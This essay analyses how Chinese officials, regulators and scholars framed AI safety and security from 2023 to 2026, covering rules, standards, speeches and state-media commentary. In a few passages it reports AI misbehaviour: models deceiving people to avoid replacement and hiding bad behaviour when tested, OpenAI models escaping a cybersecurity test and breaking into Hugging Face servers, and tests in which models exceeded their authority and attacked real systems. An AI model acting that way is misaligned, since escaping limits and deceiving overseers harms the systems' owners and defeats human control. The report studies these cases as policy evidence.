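*Chinese Assessments of AI*, two commentaries by Arcesati and Creemers on newly translated Chinese texts, notes that Huang and Yao also expected chatbots to endanger government secrets and personal data, be put to new military uses, make crime easier and cause mass unemployment. They feared a world divided into AI "haves and have-nots", with the United States using its lead to preserve its dominance. Their answer was partly to build more AI. They thought China should set up regional organisations, share training data and technology with other countries, and help them with infrastructure.

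Their article therefore supports both the political reading and the one about foreign technology. *ChatGPT as a security threat* finds that China's wider response likewise combined anxiety about falling behind the United States with concern for ideological and regime security.

Scholars were still linking AI with political security two years after the meeting. Feng Shuai and Xue Shikun of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies argue in *人工智能与政治安全形态演变* (2025) that AI is becoming part of the political security system and brings more complex risks to state power, institutions and values. They discuss AI and political security together, as the readout's list of tasks does, but their paper was published too late to explain why the commission did so.

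Security scholars discussed loss of control more explicitly in 2025. In February, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, published an essay in *People's Tribune*, a journal run by the *People's Daily*. According to Concordia AI's summary, Lu divided the risks into technical defects, misuse, and society's inadequate response. He warned about automated cyberattacks and about putting systems that nobody fully understands into nuclear command. He argued that China should add existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival, to its national security agenda, and suggested a coordinating institution that could be modelled on the American AI Safety Institute.

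Lu's proposal is some evidence against the view that the commission was already alarmed about extinction in 2023. Lu knows Chinese security policy well, and in 2025 he still thought he had to argue for putting existential risk on the agenda. He may have wanted more attention for an issue already on it, but then he would have had good reason to cite the commission's clause, and Concordia AI reports no such citation.

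Lu has also kept writing about more conventional dangers. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025), he and his colleague Cai see room for China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety, technical standards and stopping the spread of intelligent weapons. He wrote the opening chapter of a Tsinghua University report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), on the danger that terrorists and criminal gangs will misuse advanced AI.

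The clearest Chinese link between worst-case planning and AI comes from Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), he starts from bottom-line thinking and asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". He finds that existing research focuses too narrowly on the process and result of an accident, and neglects who is responsible and how the accident affects later generations. His proposals include transparent algorithms, safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and spare capacity so that one failure doesn't bring down a whole system. His argument is close to what some foreign headlines had attributed to the commission two years earlier.

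Chinese scientists had been speaking about such dangers for longer. Yi Zeng signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a dialogue looking back on 2025, he told a newspaper commentator that the core risks of superintelligent AI were failed alignment and loss of control. He cited research in which current models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid bad behaviour when they recognised a test. The security officials and scholars who explained the doctrine in 2023 rarely used such ideas.

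### Warnings against too much security

Chinese commentary on security also includes warnings against overdoing it. Fu, a vice president of CICIR, explains the general doctrine and mentions AI only as one field in a long list. He insists that "comprehensive" doesn't mean "everything" and that officials should not keep widening the definition of security, extending its boundaries or raising its status. He notes that the National Security Law defines security as a state "relatively" free of danger, and cites the Soviet Union as a country that put security before development.

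The Cyberspace Administration makes a similar argument about technology. It tells officials that no country can have absolute cybersecurity and that attackers usually have the advantage, so fast detection and recovery matter as much as prevention. It also warns them not to refuse development because of security problems, since "failure to develop is the greatest insecurity". The agency published this in the same month as its rules on chatbots, so it probably did not understand the AI clause as an order to stop the technology.

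Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons as a security threat. They argue that the comparison exaggerates the similarities between two technologies that work and spread differently, and that it relies on a Cold War view in which only two powers matter. They accept that AI poses international security risks but want governance better suited to it.

These warnings have little to do with civil liberties. Fu doesn't name a Chinese policy that has gone too far, and he criticizes the United States most sharply, accusing it of seeking absolute security at other countries' expense. When he writes that new internet technologies bring more "uncontrollable factors", he is concerned about ideological security online. His opposition to unlimited security is therefore compatible with wanting the party to control what people read.

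### Official commentary as evidence of intent

Chen's essays are good evidence of what the party wanted officials to learn and repeat, but weaker evidence of what the commission's members feared. Chen probably knew what they had discussed but had no reason to reveal it. Most academics presumably had only the same eight paragraphs as everyone else. In 2025, even Concordia AI, which reads these texts closely, found official statements on AI safety in national security "relatively vague".

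Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Fu repeats Chen's five requirements for building the new security pattern and cites Chen's article. Many authors who use the same phrase may all be following one minister, because copying official wording is safer than inventing one's own.

Censorship and self-censorship limit what Chinese scholars write about some dangers more than others. An academic can easily write that American chatbots threaten ideology, since the party holds that view, but it would be far riskier to argue in a Chinese journal that the party's control of chatbots is the greater danger. Creemers describes a common pattern in which experts close to the state study a new technology, weigh its gains and risks, and recommend policies that suit the leadership's existing goals. Scholars would therefore often write about ideological danger even if the commission had been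 thinking mostly about data leaks.

By contrast, the party has allowed people to discuss loss of control. Lu wrote about it in a journal run by the *People's Daily*, and Zeng in a newspaper. Censorship is therefore a poor explanation for why security officials hardly mentioned it in 2023. They may have thought the risk was remote, or they may not have known much about it. Either would count somewhat against the idea that the clause expressed alarm about runaway AI.

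The AI clause itself probably went undiscussed for the more mundane reason that it did not announce a new campaign. If it had, the party would have needed to explain the campaign to the people who had to carry it out, which it normally does in study packs. In April 2024, nearly a year after the meeting, Hebei University of Technology gave its staff such a pack, containing three essays on national security. One dates from after the meeting and quotes the sentence from the readout that Xinhua attributed to Xi, but not the AI clause. Its passage on technology is about ending China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

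## Laws, standards and institutions that followed

Since May 2023 the Chinese government has worked on early warning, security education and AI, as the commission asked. Neither of the two documents named in the readout is public, and officials have said little about how they are implementing them. Much more is known about the AI work, because regulators publish their rules. But regulators had started work on some of those rules before the commission met, and they quoted a different meeting when they explained the most important set.

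### The early-warning system

Two years after the meeting, the early-warning system was still unfinished. The Chinese text of the government's May 2025 white paper on national security describes a system that covers all fields, operates at several levels and has begun to take shape (*chuju chuxing*). The English edition uses a stronger phrase for the system's progress, "in place".

The government's stated plans are mostly early steps, which fits the Chinese wording better. It still wants to invest in monitoring infrastructure, develop indicators and standards, survey existing risks, train specialists, and connect the people who detect risks with those who assess them, issue warnings and respond.

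AI presumably falls under "all fields", but the government hasn't explained what an AI warning would cover or who would issue it. The white paper also mentions a separate warning system for technology, which Xi had called for in January 2019. In *科技安全风险监测预警体系构建研究*, Liu Xiaofeng and colleagues (2024) were still discussing how to design one. They divide the dangers into growing rivalry over technology, dependence on foreign suppliers, improper use of technology, and problems developing talent. Only improper use has much to do with AI safety. They propose a set of indicators and a warning procedure, and recommend that the state set up a body to guide the work. This recommendation suggests that no such body was openly at work, though they may not have known about a secret system.

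The commission's document was meant to speed up existing work, as its title indicates. The Data Security Law of 2021, for example, already provided for an early-warning system for data security.

The evidence is clearer for AI as a tool for early warning than as a danger to watch for. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy and government. According to China Media Project, the plan includes a security system in which people and AI work together, partly through early warning. A research unit under the Jiangxi provincial government wants to predict incidents from data that "grid workers", who keep watch over small neighbourhoods, upload from handheld terminals. This might be what the readout's "technology empowerment" looks like in practice, though Jiangxi may have had the idea independently of the commission.

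### Security education and the ministry's WeChat account

The Ministry of State Security opened its WeChat account on 31 July 2023, two months after the commission adopted its document on education (Bloomberg, *China's Spy Agency Takes to WeChat in Espionage Crackdown*, 2023). Greitens soon wrote that the two may be linked.

She later said in South China Morning Post's *China spy agency widens remit as well as reach* that the account might be a response to the revised Counter-Espionage Law as well as the education document. The law requires security agencies to mobilise the people against spies, and the ministry referred to it in the account's first post. The newspaper also quoted Xie Maosong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, who recognised the "signature traits" of the minister, Chen Yixin, in the account. Chen's previous employer, the party commission that oversees the police and courts,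 had run a similar account while he was its secretary-general.

The best evidence for the education document is the ministry's description of the account. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens 2025) quotes a post from late 2023 that calls the account "an important platform" for promoting Xi's security doctrine and educating everyone about national security. Chen also cited the account as an example of security education in his April 2024 essay.

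The party had already promoted security education for years. It has held an annual National Security Education Day since 2016, and the Ministry of Education issued instructions for schools and universities in 2018 and 2020. The document probably helped, but the evidence supports little more than Greitens's "may be."

The posts are mostly about foreign spies. Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* counts 269 posts in 2025. The ministry warned about strangers who pay students to film military airfields, foreign scholars who offer consulting work, and smart televisions that show illegal foreign programmes. It has also posted about AI, including the warning on poisoned training data, but AI is a small part of its education campaign.

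### The generative AI rules

The rules on generative AI are the obvious candidate for a result of the AI clause. The regulator published them six weeks after the meeting, and they were the first binding rules in the world aimed specifically at this technology, according to *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*. The order of events is less favourable to that idea:

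- **11 April 2023:** the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes a draft.
- **28 April:** the Politburo calls for developing general AI and preventing its risks.
- **10 May:** the period for public comment ends.
- **23 May:** an internal meeting of the Cyberspace Administration adopts the rules.
- **30 May:** the Central National Security Commission meets.
- **10 July:** the heads of seven agencies issue the rules.
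- **13 July:** the Cyberspace Administration posts them on its website.
- **15 August:** the rules take effect.

The preamble to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) shows that the regulator adopted the rules a week before the commission met. It had already drafted them and collected comments by then, so the readout can't have started this work. The regulator's leaders might have seen the commission's list of tasks in advance, but the commission's staff could just as easily have read the public draft and written the AI clause with it in mind. Both bodies may also have been reacting to ChatGPT largely independently.

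The commission could still have influenced the rules between 23 May and 10 July, while six other agencies were agreeing to them. No public record shows what changed in those seven weeks. However, the changes from the draft to the final version mostly favour companies, whereas a commission alarmed about AI would presumably have pushed for stricter rules. The final rules drop the three-month deadline for fixing a model and require a security assessment only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, attributes several of the important changes to public and private feedback.

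In an official question-and-answer document on the rules, the regulator gives three reasons for issuing them. The first is the Politburo's April sentence on general AI, which the regulator attributes to Xi. The second is the problems that came with the technology's rapid growth (false information, violations of privacy, weak data security and discrimination), and the third is the need to apply existing laws. The regulator did not quote the commission's readout, although it had been public for six weeks by July. It may have preferred the Politburo's sentence because that sounded friendlier to business.

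The Cyberspace Administration was the lead agency issuing the rules, joined by the economic planning agency, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security (the police), and the broadcasting regulator. The Ministry of State Security was not involved. The Chinese text names four laws as its basis, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. It doesn't mention the commission or the National Security Law.

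The rules deal with many dangers, but political content comes first, as it did in the draft. Generated material must not encourage separatism or damage the country's image, for example. Providers must also guard against discrimination, respect copyright and privacy, keep children from becoming addicted to their services, and label synthetic images and video. If they find illegal content, they must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.

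A company or laboratory that doesn't offer its system to the Chinese public is exempt, however powerful the system is. This exemption suggests that the state worries more about what chatbots tell people than about losing control of advanced AI, since a dangerous model could escape or fail before anyone sold access to it. A Carnegie Endowment (2023) study similarly found that information control was a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

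In practice the rules work much like a licensing system. According to Concordia AI's review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025), developers of public chatbots and image generators must test them against a bank of questions and give regulators access before launch. Both the provincial and the national regulator must approve. By the end of 2024, regulators had registered 302 systems.

The generative AI rules support the political reading of China's AI policy, but they are poor evidence that the commission was directing it. Chinese regulators had been producing a major set of AI rules about once a year since 2021, so a new measure would probably have followed soon after the commission's meeting whenever it was held. Showing influence would require more than the order of events, such as an official citation, a draft that changed after the meeting in the direction the commission wanted, or a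 new role for the security agencies. No such evidence is public for these rules. The commission often works through secret documents, so it may have had an influence that outsiders can't see.

### Data and emergencies

Later measures raise the same questions about their origins. None is known to cite the commission's May 2023 meeting.

| Measure | Who led | Under way before the meeting? | Main danger |
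|---|---|---|---|
| Network data regulations, 2024 | State Council, from a Cyberspace Administration draft | Yes, draft of November 2021 | leaks and misuse of data |
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | party leadership and State Council | A 2005 plan existed; the AI item is new | large emergencies |
| Generative AI security standards, April 2025 | national cybersecurity standards committee | No, but they build on the 2023 rules | forbidden content, discrimination, violations of rights |
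| Cybersecurity Law amendment, October 2025 | national legislature, from a Cyberspace Administration draft | Yes, draft of September 2022, without the AI article | cyberattacks, with a general article on AI |
| Promise of faster AI legislation, November 2026 | economic planning agency | Xi made a similar call in January 2019 | AI safety in general |

Premier Li Qiang, one of the commission's deputy chairs, led the State Council meeting that approved the network data regulations on 30 August 2024. He certainly knew what the commission had asked for, but nothing in the official summary of the meeting suggests that he treated the regulations as the commission's project. The agenda also included insurance, food supply and flood defences on the Hai River, and the summary explains the data rules mainly by the needs of the digital economy. Companies and agencies must protect data according to its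 type and importance and know who is responsible for it, while lawful data continues to flow freely. One article of the final regulations requires providers of generative AI to manage the security of their training data.

The emergency plan, which sets out how China prevents, handles and recovers from major disasters, is closer to the commission's language about worst cases. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the government added AI safety to the risks officials should monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and unusual financial events. This is some evidence that the leadership sees AI as a possible source of disaster. It also supports reading *anquan* as "safety", because animal epidemics seldom involve a hostile agent.

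But the plan appeared 21 months after the commission met, and Concordia AI traces the plan's AI item to a party decision of July 2024. The item is also only an entry in a list, too brief for an official to know which kind of AI emergency to prepare for. It could refer to a failed control system, a flood of fake videos during an earthquake, or a model that nobody can shut down.

The government came closest to reporting progress on the AI clause in its May 2025 white paper. A heading in the chapter on emerging fields lists the security of networks, data and AI in the same order as the clause, separated by list commas, which is further evidence that the commission meant three fields. The English edition translates the AI part as "safety and security", so official translators had stopped choosing between the two words by then.

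Under that heading the government describes better coordination of cybersecurity, the Data Security Law, and a system for supervising and assessing AI. It also gives a reason for this work, which the commission had not given, saying that technology in emerging fields has developed faster than its "security governance". That lag would explain the instruction to "raise the level" of governance, even if there was no sudden alarm. However, the government wrote this two years later, and *AI Safety in China #21* (Concordia AI, 2025) observes that the government did not name any specific type of AI risk.

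### The security standards

On 25 April 2025 the government finalised three national standards that give the most detailed official account of what AI developers must guard against. They took effect that November. The main one lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to certain uses. Developers are to check for these when they filter training data, adjust the model, monitor users' prompts and screen the model's answers. The other two cover training data and its labelling.

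Concordia AI found that the standards tightened some requirements from the 2024 drafts and loosened others. Developers must now use at least 200 examples of each risk when they fine-tune a model, but the share of labelled data that must concern security fell from 30 to 3 percent. The standards are formally voluntary, but companies have to submit much of the required material when they register a chatbot, so few can ignore them.

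In February 2024 the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document on which the main standard is based. It mentioned "long-term" risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help users make malware and biological or chemical weapons. The committee removed this passage before it issued the draft standard, and didn't put it back. The drafters therefore knew about these risks but left them out of the standard that companies follow in practice, perhaps because they thought the tests were not ready. Almost two years after the commission's meeting, Chinese regulators were still mostly checking what chatbots said.

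The same committee addressed the larger dangers in less binding documents. Its September 2024 framework on AI safety covers loss of control and biological misuse, and in January 2025 it published a draft plan for 24 current and future standards. The plan proposes a guide to "guardrails" against loss of control, although Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

New institutions have had a similarly uncertain role. The Shanghai and Beijing city governments set up AI safety laboratories in 2024, but by early 2025 there was no news of what the Shanghai laboratory was doing. In February 2025 leading universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks announced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Concordia AI notes that the association claimed government backing, but that officials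 had not yet publicly endorsed it. Its domestic mandate and its ability to test models were unclear. None of these bodies is known to answer to the commission.

### AI in legislation

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It also encourages using AI to defend networks, but gives companies no specific new duty. Legislators added the article in the last stage of a revision that had begun before the commission met and at first dealt mostly with penalties. They also wrote the Comprehensive National Security Concept into the law. The amendments do not mention the commission's meeting, but this means little because Chinese statutes rarely cite party meetings.

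A general AI law has made much less progress. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan, released a week after the meeting, listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. Ministries propose items for these plans well in advance, so the listing was probably not a response to the meeting's AI clause. The law did not follow. The 2024 plan repeated the item, and the 2025 plan reduced it to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI".

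Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one group of scholars in drafting a model AI law, argued that the government had changed its approach to AI legislation without abandoning it. In the essays that Concordia AI summarises, she expects the government to add AI provisions to existing laws, such as rules on assisted driving in the road traffic law, and to issue small, targeted regulations before attempting a comprehensive law. An official in the legislature had described much the same approach in July 2024. The Cybersecurity Law amendment fits her prediction well.

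Official statements about the pace of AI legislation have been inconsistent. In March 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. Two months later the government said in the white paper that it was speeding up legislation on AI, biotechnology and self-driving vehicles. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

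The planning agency had helped issue the 2023 rules, but its main job is managing the economy, so its promise suggests that concern with AI safety had spread well beyond the security agencies by late 2026. The promise is weaker evidence of urgency, since Xi had asked for faster AI legislation almost eight years earlier. If the Central National Security Commission had urgently wanted a general AI law in May 2023, its members could have used their rank to start work on one much sooner.

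## Later leadership statements on AI security

Since May 2023, party leaders have said much more about AI and become more specific about its dangers, though they don't agree on which danger comes first. In July 2024 the Central Committee listed AI among threats to public safety. In September 2026 the minister of state security listed political security first, and that November the party's theory journal published an essay warning that AI might endanger human survival. These statements differ partly because they had different writers and audiences.

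### The Third Plenum decision

On 18 July 2024 the Central Committee adopted a long reform programme at its third plenum, a meeting held about once every five years to set economic and social policy. The party published the text three days later, according to CGTN's *Resolution of CPC Central Committee on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024). In the official English translation of one clause, the party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan gives a more literal version, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) calls it an "AI security supervision system", so translators were still divided over whether to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security".

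The plenum went further than the commission. In 2023 the commission asked officials to raise the level of existing governance, while the Central Committee now wanted a new system. A Central Committee decision also carries more weight than one task listed in the summary of a closed meeting.

The clause's position in the decision is a better guide to its meaning than its wording. Sheehan found it in the national security section, in a subsection on "public security governance" that also covers disaster relief. Food and drug safety and biological hazards come earlier in the list, and a call to strengthen cybersecurity comes immediately before AI. He concludes that the party had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural or industrial disasters. He is confident that the clause isn't about chatbot output, because the decision deals with generative AI content elsewhere. Bloomberg's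 highlights also separate the two topics, listing the management of generative AI alongside internet management reform, and AI supervision as its own item.

The commission's readout mentioned AI immediately after political security. Fourteen months later, the plenum's decision again listed AI near cybersecurity, but this time also with unsafe food, biological hazards and disasters. The leadership may have changed its mind about what kind of problem AI is, or it may have held the same view all along and only then had the space to explain it, since the decision is many times longer than the readout.

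The party also explained this clause, which it hadn't done for the commission's statement, but the explanations are only partly helpful. Two publishing houses, one under the party's propaganda department and the other under its personnel department, produced a question-and-answer study guide to the decision, and CSIS has translated excerpts from the guide. An official explainer that Sheehan read mentions risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but none of the dangers that Western researchers associate with the most advanced systems. The same three risks appear in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, so the explainer may simply repeat an old list. A later *People's Daily* article was more up to date, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

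China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) cited the decision as proof that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda", and noted that members of the Politburo had recently acknowledged that AI could have disastrous effects on humanity. The first point is fair, but the second reflects statements by individual leaders, since the clause doesn't describe any disaster.

A security specialist published an essay on the clause that December. The specialist runs the office of a research centre on the Comprehensive National Security Concept at CICIR, the think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay describes AI as the newest and most prominent field of national security, and its author expects AI safety to be a key area of work for five years because the plenum had included it. The dangers listed include deepfakes, AI-assisted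 hacking, models that nobody can explain, and the possibility that China develops AI more slowly than other countries. The author also wants to stop people misusing AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The essay doesn't directly discuss loss of control, although the author accepts that scientific innovations can cause catastrophes.

### The Politburo and the white paper in 2025

On 28 February 2025 the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. Xi presented AI safety as an important part of national security, according to Concordia AI, and the session put AI under public security, along with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity. It favoured preventing harm over dealing with it afterwards. The list closely matches the plenum's, so the leaders were probably just carrying that decision forward, but two high-ranking texts now grouped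 AI with accidents and epidemics.

The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April, its first on the subject since 2018. Most of the readout, translated in full in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is about catching up and winning. Xi called for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, more computing power, favourable tax and procurement policies, and AI education at every level of schooling. In one paragraph near the end, he warned that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and said China should write laws and ethical rules faster and build systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

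The commission had asked for better AI governance and a national early-warning system as separate tasks. In April 2025 Xi asked for early warning about AI in particular.

The April readout also helps clarify the word "controllable", which Sheehan thinks leaders had long used mainly to mean China's own control over the technology. Xi wanted AI hardware and software to be *zizhu kekong*, or "autonomously controllable", the usual phrase for technology whose supply foreigners can't cut off. He also wanted AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable, a phrase that comes at the end of the paragraph on risks, directly after emergency response. Since the party has a separate expression for independence from foreign suppliers, "controllable" in the second phrase probably now means something else. It could mean keeping a faulty system in check or keeping its output politically acceptable, but the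 readout doesn't specify which.

The government's white paper on national security followed in May. It is the most direct successor to the commission's readout because it covers the whole security doctrine, but it doesn't name a specific AI danger either.

In November 2025 the Politburo held a separate study session on governing the "online environment", a term that largely refers to what people post and read online. The leadership evidently regards this as a different subject from the development and supervision of AI, though AI-generated material falls under both.

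### From the Five-Year Plan to Xi's Shanghai speech

In October 2025 the party released its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The security section calls for stronger capabilities in a list of emerging fields that begins with networks, data and AI, in the same order the commission used in 2023. Later items include biology, nuclear security, space, the deep sea and the polar regions. The list treats AI as one new frontier among many, much as Chen Yixin did in his April 2023 article, and does not indicate which AI dangers the planners had in mind.

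In a September 2026 essay summarised by Caixin, Chen, the minister of state security, called for carrying out the plan's arrangements for modernising the national security system and its capabilities, and for "speeding up" efforts to raise the level of AI governance. The commission used nearly the same wording for both in 2023, but its clause on governance covered networks and data as well as AI. The call for speed is also new for AI, since the commission had applied it to only one of its five tasks, the early-warning system.

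Xi himself spoke about loss of control over AI on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the second of his four points, which was about risk, he asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English version). Near the end, in the Chinese text, he added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (*fangfan shikong*).

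He also asked his audience to take seriously both the "inherent" and the "secondary" risks of AI. The Chinese word for "inherent", *neisheng*, means "arising from within". Such a risk can exist without a spy or hacker, so *anquan* in this passage must include safety in the engineering sense. None of the earlier leadership texts makes this as clear.

The phrase about human control was older than the speech. It appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Sheehan traces it to a September 2021 set of ethical norms written by an expert committee of the science ministry. The commission's drafters could have used it in May 2023, but they wrote a vaguer clause. They may not have thought of it, or they may have wanted something broad enough to cover three fields.

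Xi was speaking to foreign guests, and parts of the speech would have sounded odd at a meeting of his own security commission. In the same paragraph he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", presumably referring to American export controls, although the party had by then been listing AI as a field of national security for almost five years. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, so the warning about control was part of an offer of Chinese leadership.

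State media also treated loss of control as only part of his message. Two days later, a Xinhua commentary on the passage about risk focused on biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data, and mentioned only briefly that AI might get out of control and turn against human welfare.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration. It is the most detailed account of AI's dangers from any senior Chinese security official. *人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on the financial news site JRJ, sets out his six risks in this order:

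1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale.
2. **Hacking.** AI finds software flaws, links them into attacks and carries out complex intrusions, so attackers need less skill and money. China's critical infrastructure is exposed.
3. **Spying and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies collect data with AI tools, and Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign AI products.
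4. **Monopoly.** Countries with a lead in AI use blacklists, export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can magnify prejudice, it is hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision, and the law lags behind.
6. **War.** Algorithms increasingly decide who sees, judges and strikes best. Chen's example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

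Chen calls the first of these a direct threat to "China's political, institutional and ideological security", as translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). To support this, he says that by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products and that the models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text they read and write) every day.

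Chen's six headings do not include loss of control. In almost every case the danger comes from people, whether foreign spies, hackers, hostile propagandists or governments that restrict exports. The fifth heading comes closest to covering a system that misbehaves by itself, but there he is worried about bias and legal responsibility. He also discusses an open-source AI agent nicknamed "lobster", which controls a user's computer and became a craze in China in the first half of 2026. His complaint is that outsiders can take over its permissions remotely and that it leaks users' data, not that it might disobey.

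*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, a translation with commentary in the French journal *Le Grand Continent* (2026), takes the essay as a sign that the party worries mainly about its own grip on politics. It contrasts American executives who were calling for a slowdown with Chinese leaders who had kept quiet about the runaway pace of AI. The argument is convincing as an account of Chen's priorities but less convincing for the leadership as a whole, since Xi had asked for measures against loss of control only two months earlier. Chen's ministry exists to fight subversion and espionage, so he would probably start with those threats whatever the technology.

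Chen was also concerned about competition, and his essay opens by describing AI as the main arena of global technological rivalry (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). He summarises the party's policy as treating innovation as the driving force and security as "the baseline requirement". His proposals follow from both concerns. According to China Daily, he wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning, more research on chips and software, and faster legislation. The proposed platform is the clearest sign so far of an early-warning system meant for AI, but Chen was still calling for it to be set up in September 2026.

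### AI that escapes human constraints

While Chen was writing about propaganda and spies, other official outlets had started to discuss AI systems that break rules without being told to. The immediate cause was an accident in July 2026, when models from the American company OpenAI escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

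The website of *Qiushi* covered the incident on 24 July in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary signed Zhong Yan (2026). It opens with the line "What humanity has long worried about has finally happened". Zhong compares the models to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers, and writes that they had no malice and were only pursuing a goal too single-mindedly. Zhong quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans lose control of AI completely, gives Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated, and sides with those who think the risk is real. Zhong then blames American policy for leaving safety to the market, so the commentary also promotes the Chinese approach.

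Two weeks later, a *People's Daily* commentary by Meng Fanzhe (2026), *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, used the same incident in a similar way. Meng writes that OpenAI's models had gone out of control, and that the victims' engineers could finish their investigation only with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because the safety guardrails on several closed models kept them from analysing the attack. State media had good propaganda reasons to report this failure prominently, and might have been slower to discuss loss of control if the models had been Chinese.

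Some of the discussion was more technical. In October, Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reported in *AI越界警示* (Hu, 2026) that the academy's own tests found that some leading models, under certain conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu describes a shift in risk from what AI says to what it does. But the incidents don't prove that AI in general is out of control, still less that it is conscious, and some of the tests were run with safeguards switched off that ordinary users would have. Practical remedies include isolating networks, giving agents as few permissions as possible and asking a person to confirm any action that involves money or production equipment.

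*Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November, in an essay on the global governance of AI signed Qing Yuan, probably a pen name. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026) covers deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons before turning to what Qing Yuan calls a more alarming problem. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves itself and soon far surpasses people, Qing Yuan writes that AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

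Chinese scientists had been making this argument for years. In a 2021 paper, Gao Wen, the computer scientist who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, and his co-authors warned that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic unless people took precautions. The idea appeared in the party's most authoritative journal only five years later. The editors seem to have been comfortable with it, because a digest on the journal's website repeated the whole passage on 27 November.

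Qing Yuan's essay doesn't mention political security or ideology. It discusses fake recordings of politicians as a problem for public opinion in many countries, a framing suited to foreign readers. It puts loss of control first, whereas Chen's essay leaves that subject out and puts the party's own security first.

But most of Qing Yuan's essay is about other things. Qing Yuan complains that a few rich countries have most of the large models and investment, and that "individual countries" split the world's supply chains with export controls. Qing Yuan recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, on the grounds that the major powers don't trust each other enough for anything harder. That is reasonable, but someone who thought human survival was in danger soon would probably want to discuss it earlier.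 The warning also comes from a signed essay, not a leadership decision, so it doesn't bind any ministry.

### Worst-case planning for AI

The main texts mention political control, hacking and loss of control in different places, and use only some of the party's terms for planning against disaster.

| Text | Political control | Cyber risk | Loss of control | Planning for the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
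| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | separate passage on generative AI | item just before AI | not named | AI listed with disasters and epidemics |
| Politburo, February 2025 | not linked to AI | in the same list | not named | prevention in advance |
| Politburo, April 2025 | not named | not named | AI to be "controllable" | early warning and emergency response |
| White paper, May 2025 | separate heading | grouped with AI | not named | no AI scenario |
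| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | not named | "malicious use" | named | early warning, emergency response, safety "bottom line" |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | first risk | second risk | not among the six | early-warning platform, "bottom line" |
| *Qiushi*, November 2026 | not named | attacks on water and power | named, with a threat to survival | early warning, emergency response, safety "bottom line" |

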